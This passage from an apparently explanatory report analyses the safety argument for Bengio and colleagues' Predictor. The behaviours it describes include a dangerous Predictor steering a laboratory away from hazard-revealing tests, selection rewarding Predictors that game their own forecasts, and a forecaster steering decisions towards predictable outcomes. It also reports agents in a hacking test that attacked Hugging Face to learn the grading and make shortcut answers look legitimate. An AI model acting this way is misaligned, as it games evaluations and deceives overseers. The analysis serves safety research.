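The safety argument requires the dataset to serve purely as evidence, which means that nobody assembled it to give the resulting Predictor's deployment a particular effect. Bengio and colleagues think such an effect would be difficult to produce on purpose and very unlikely to arise by accident. In the experiment loop, however, Predictor A and the people who use it determine which new evidence Predictor B gets.

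That doesn't break the requirement by itself. As the example of the technician and his healthy cells suggested, a choice of experiment misleads an ideal learner only if it depended on relevant information the learner lacks. The framework includes which observations people collected as well as what they found, and it allows an earlier Predictor's suggestions to be among the causes of the new data. If A's tests are the ones with the highest information gain, and the laboratory records every test and result, the June dataset seems neutral enough.

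It is less neutral if the director chooses tests for their effect on B. Suppose her drug has a 30% chance of working, and a funder will pay for a trial if B's estimate is at least 50%. A decisive test would get her the money 30% of the time. She could instead choose a lenient test that passes every working drug and three in seven useless ones. Her drug then has a 60% chance of passing (0.30 + 0.70 × 3/7). Half of the drugs that pass will work, so B's estimate of 50% is correct, but she gets the money twice as often as with the decisive test.

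Nobody has lied or hidden a result, and A and B have no goals. A would help her find the lenient test if she asked, because it answers questions honestly. Yet she has designed the data so that deploying B has the effect she wants. The harm here is modest, but she could use the same trick to get a dangerous experiment past a guardrail with a fixed threshold.

The loop could fail more seriously if A were one of the rare dangerous Predictors and steered the laboratory away from every test that would reveal a certain hazard. B could then match its posterior perfectly and still miss the hazard. B wouldn't count as dangerous under the theorem, because the definition relies on that same posterior.

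So the neutrality of each dataset depends on the Predictors before it. Suppose the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 5,000 for each run, and the data stay neutral as long as every earlier Predictor was safe. Over 50 runs, the chance of getting at least one dangerous Predictor is then at most 1%. A laboratory could also choose some of its tests at random, without using the Predictor, to make it harder for any Predictor to keep a hazard out of the data.

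### Keeping the Predictor whose experiments turn out best

The loop changes if developers choose between Predictors based on laboratory results. Suppose a company gives each of five laboratories a different Predictor, and after a year keeps the one that forecast its laboratory's results most accurately. One suggested tests on a hardy line of cells that almost always respond the same way, and was right 95% of the time. Another suggested tests on patients' tumours, and was right 70% of the time. The company keeps and copies the first, even though staff learned far more from the tests the second suggested.

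Although human technicians ran every test and the company wanted only accuracy, the company still selected a Predictor for making its own prediction task easier. Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule this out by forbidding developers to choose between versions of a Predictor based on their errors after deployment. Choosing by the number of cures would also break the rule, and could favour a Predictor that was good at persuading directors.

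In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed how much difference such selection can make. Their learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But if it forecast more than 0.5 for one, the other became less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. With ordinary training, the learner almost never exploited this. Then the researchers trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups often learned to make the false forecast, although the measure of accuracy hadn't changed.

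The same thing happened in a simulated news service. Selection made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. Moving the learners between environments, so that none stayed to benefit from its own influence, largely fixed the problem in the simple test but not in the news service. A company that rotated its Predictors between laboratories might also find that the problem remained. Krueger and colleagues also point out that removing an incentive doesn't rule out the behaviour, which can still occur by chance.

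The more selection there is, the weaker the bound becomes. Picking one of five independently trained Predictors can at most multiply the probability of a dangerous one by five, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000 in the earlier illustration. If the company keeps making five varied copies of the winner and picking again, each round could, in the worst case, multiply the probability by another five. After ten rounds the factor would be almost ten million, which would make the bound useless.

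Rewarding results can also give an AI a reason to interfere with how people measure them. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests that had found a way to calculate the answers without doing the work. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked so that their answers would look legitimate. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, says that even after the rewards stop, a system trained by rewarding results keeps behaving as if they were still coming.

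This makes the requirement awkward to keep. Most organisations replace a tool that disappoints them with one that has worked better elsewhere. If developers then train more Predictors like the popular one, their customers have in effect made the selection. To meet the requirement, developers would have to compare Predictors on fixed data and sometimes stay with one that had produced less impressive experiments.

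### Predictions that change the result

A forecast can change what it forecasts even if nobody selects for that effect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative, and calls a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce would give the same model.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) analyzes the effect of repeated retraining. Suppose the AI forecasts how many useful results a line of research will produce in a year. The research would produce two on its merits, plus half a result for each one forecast, because the director gives more staff to promising work. A forecast of 8 therefore leads to 6 results. If the retrained AI then forecasts 6, the laboratory gets 5. With further retraining, the number falls to 4.5 and approaches 4. A forecast of 4 comes true, but it is twice what the research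 would produce on its merits.

The first three forecasts are enough to work this out. They fell from 8 to 6 and then to 5. The second drop is half the first, so each forecast result adds half a real one. Subtracting half of 8 from 6 leaves the 2 results that the research would have produced anyway. This method works only if the forecasts' influence stays the same from year to year.

If each forecast result led to one more real result, the forecasts would rise from 8 to 10 to 12 and never settle. Hardt proves that penalising large predictions strongly enough will stop this. With one such penalty, the forecasts would settle at 2. But a forecast of 2 leads to 4 results, so the AI would be wrong every year. That may be fine for ranking lines of research, but Scientist AI is supposed to give true probabilities. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when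 predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the release of a prediction as an intervention. The Predictor estimates what would happen if the scaffold released a given number, and the scaffold looks for a number that would still be right once people had heard it. In symbols, it looks for a q such that

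q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate that y is true in context x, and Q̃ is the number released.

There may be more than one such number. Suppose a funder pays for a drug trial if the AI gives it at least a 50% chance of success. With the money, the chance is 70%, and without it, 10%. Either forecast would be correct if the AI announced it. Rewarding accuracy after the event would favour 10%, because the outcome is easier to predict without the money. The average squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.21 for 70%, so the AI would learn to get the trial cancelled. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson explains that, in general, a forecaster that optimises for accuracy has an incentive to steer the decision-maker towards more predictable actions. Hudson proposes making several forecasters compete, so that none gains by doing this.

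If developers train the Predictor on fixed data, it has no such incentive, but something still has to choose between 70% and 10%. In LawZero's design, the scaffold chooses by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the number less likely to lead to harm. That choice determines whether the trial takes place, and in making it the scaffold acts as an agent under this report's definition.

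Sometimes any probability the AI announces will be wrong, because the staff act on the announcement. Suppose they will sterilise their equipment again only if the AI gives contamination at least a 50% chance. Sterilising cuts the real chance from 70% to 10%. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then release the number closest to being right. Here that is just under 50%, which is about 20 points too low, whereas 50% would be 40 points too high. But the staff won't sterilise their equipment after hearing that number, so the most accurate announcement leaves them with a 70% chance of contamination.

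The director can avoid this problem by asking for the chance of contamination if the staff sterilise again and the chance if they don't. The answers, 10% and 70%, stay true whatever the staff do when they hear them. The problem came from requesting one number when the result depended on a decision people had yet to make. In a laboratory, a good scaffold could often condition its questions on that decision instead.

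### Turning the Predictor into an agent

In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin that an honest Predictor could also be the basis of an agent. You would ask it for the probability that each possible action will achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then use those probabilities to choose an action. "You can actually just produce a policy out of it," he said. He admitted that he had focused too much on the non-agentic version when presenting his work, while people were demanding agents.

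In the system Lu and Bengio describe, the scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates what each action would do. If the scaffold proposed installing a software patch, for instance, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch would repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. Fixed criteria would then determine whether the action goes ahead.

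Bengio expects that modifying the Predictor's training will make it possible to give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The 2026 theorem doesn't provide that guarantee because it excludes agentic scaffolds. It would still apply to the Predictor inside the agent, as long as the developers never trained that Predictor on the results of the agent's actions.

If the cancer laboratory replaced its technicians with robots and let the scaffold choose the tests, C_bad and R_shell wouldn't change, because they describe how the developers made the Predictor. LawZero's argument doesn't assume that humans run the experiments, and having them do so wouldn't make a Predictor safe if developers had selected it for its results. The argument that the AI is safe because it can only make suggestions is much weaker, since it fails once somebody writes code that sends the top suggestion to a robot.

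There will be pressure to write that code. One commenter on the interview thought that an army whose AI fires the gun would have a structural advantage over one whose AI tells soldiers where to aim. Laboratories are in less of a hurry than soldiers, but those with cheap, repetitive experiments already have good reasons to automate.

Removing the technicians would also remove some protection against the dangers that the theorem does not cover, including misuse and the slow accumulation of small risks. People still have a limited role in Lu and Bengio's design. They decide in advance which kinds of action need human approval, and the software allows the rest if they pass its checks. In Yan's experiment with AI assistants, the people who set rules in advance let through the most unwanted actions.
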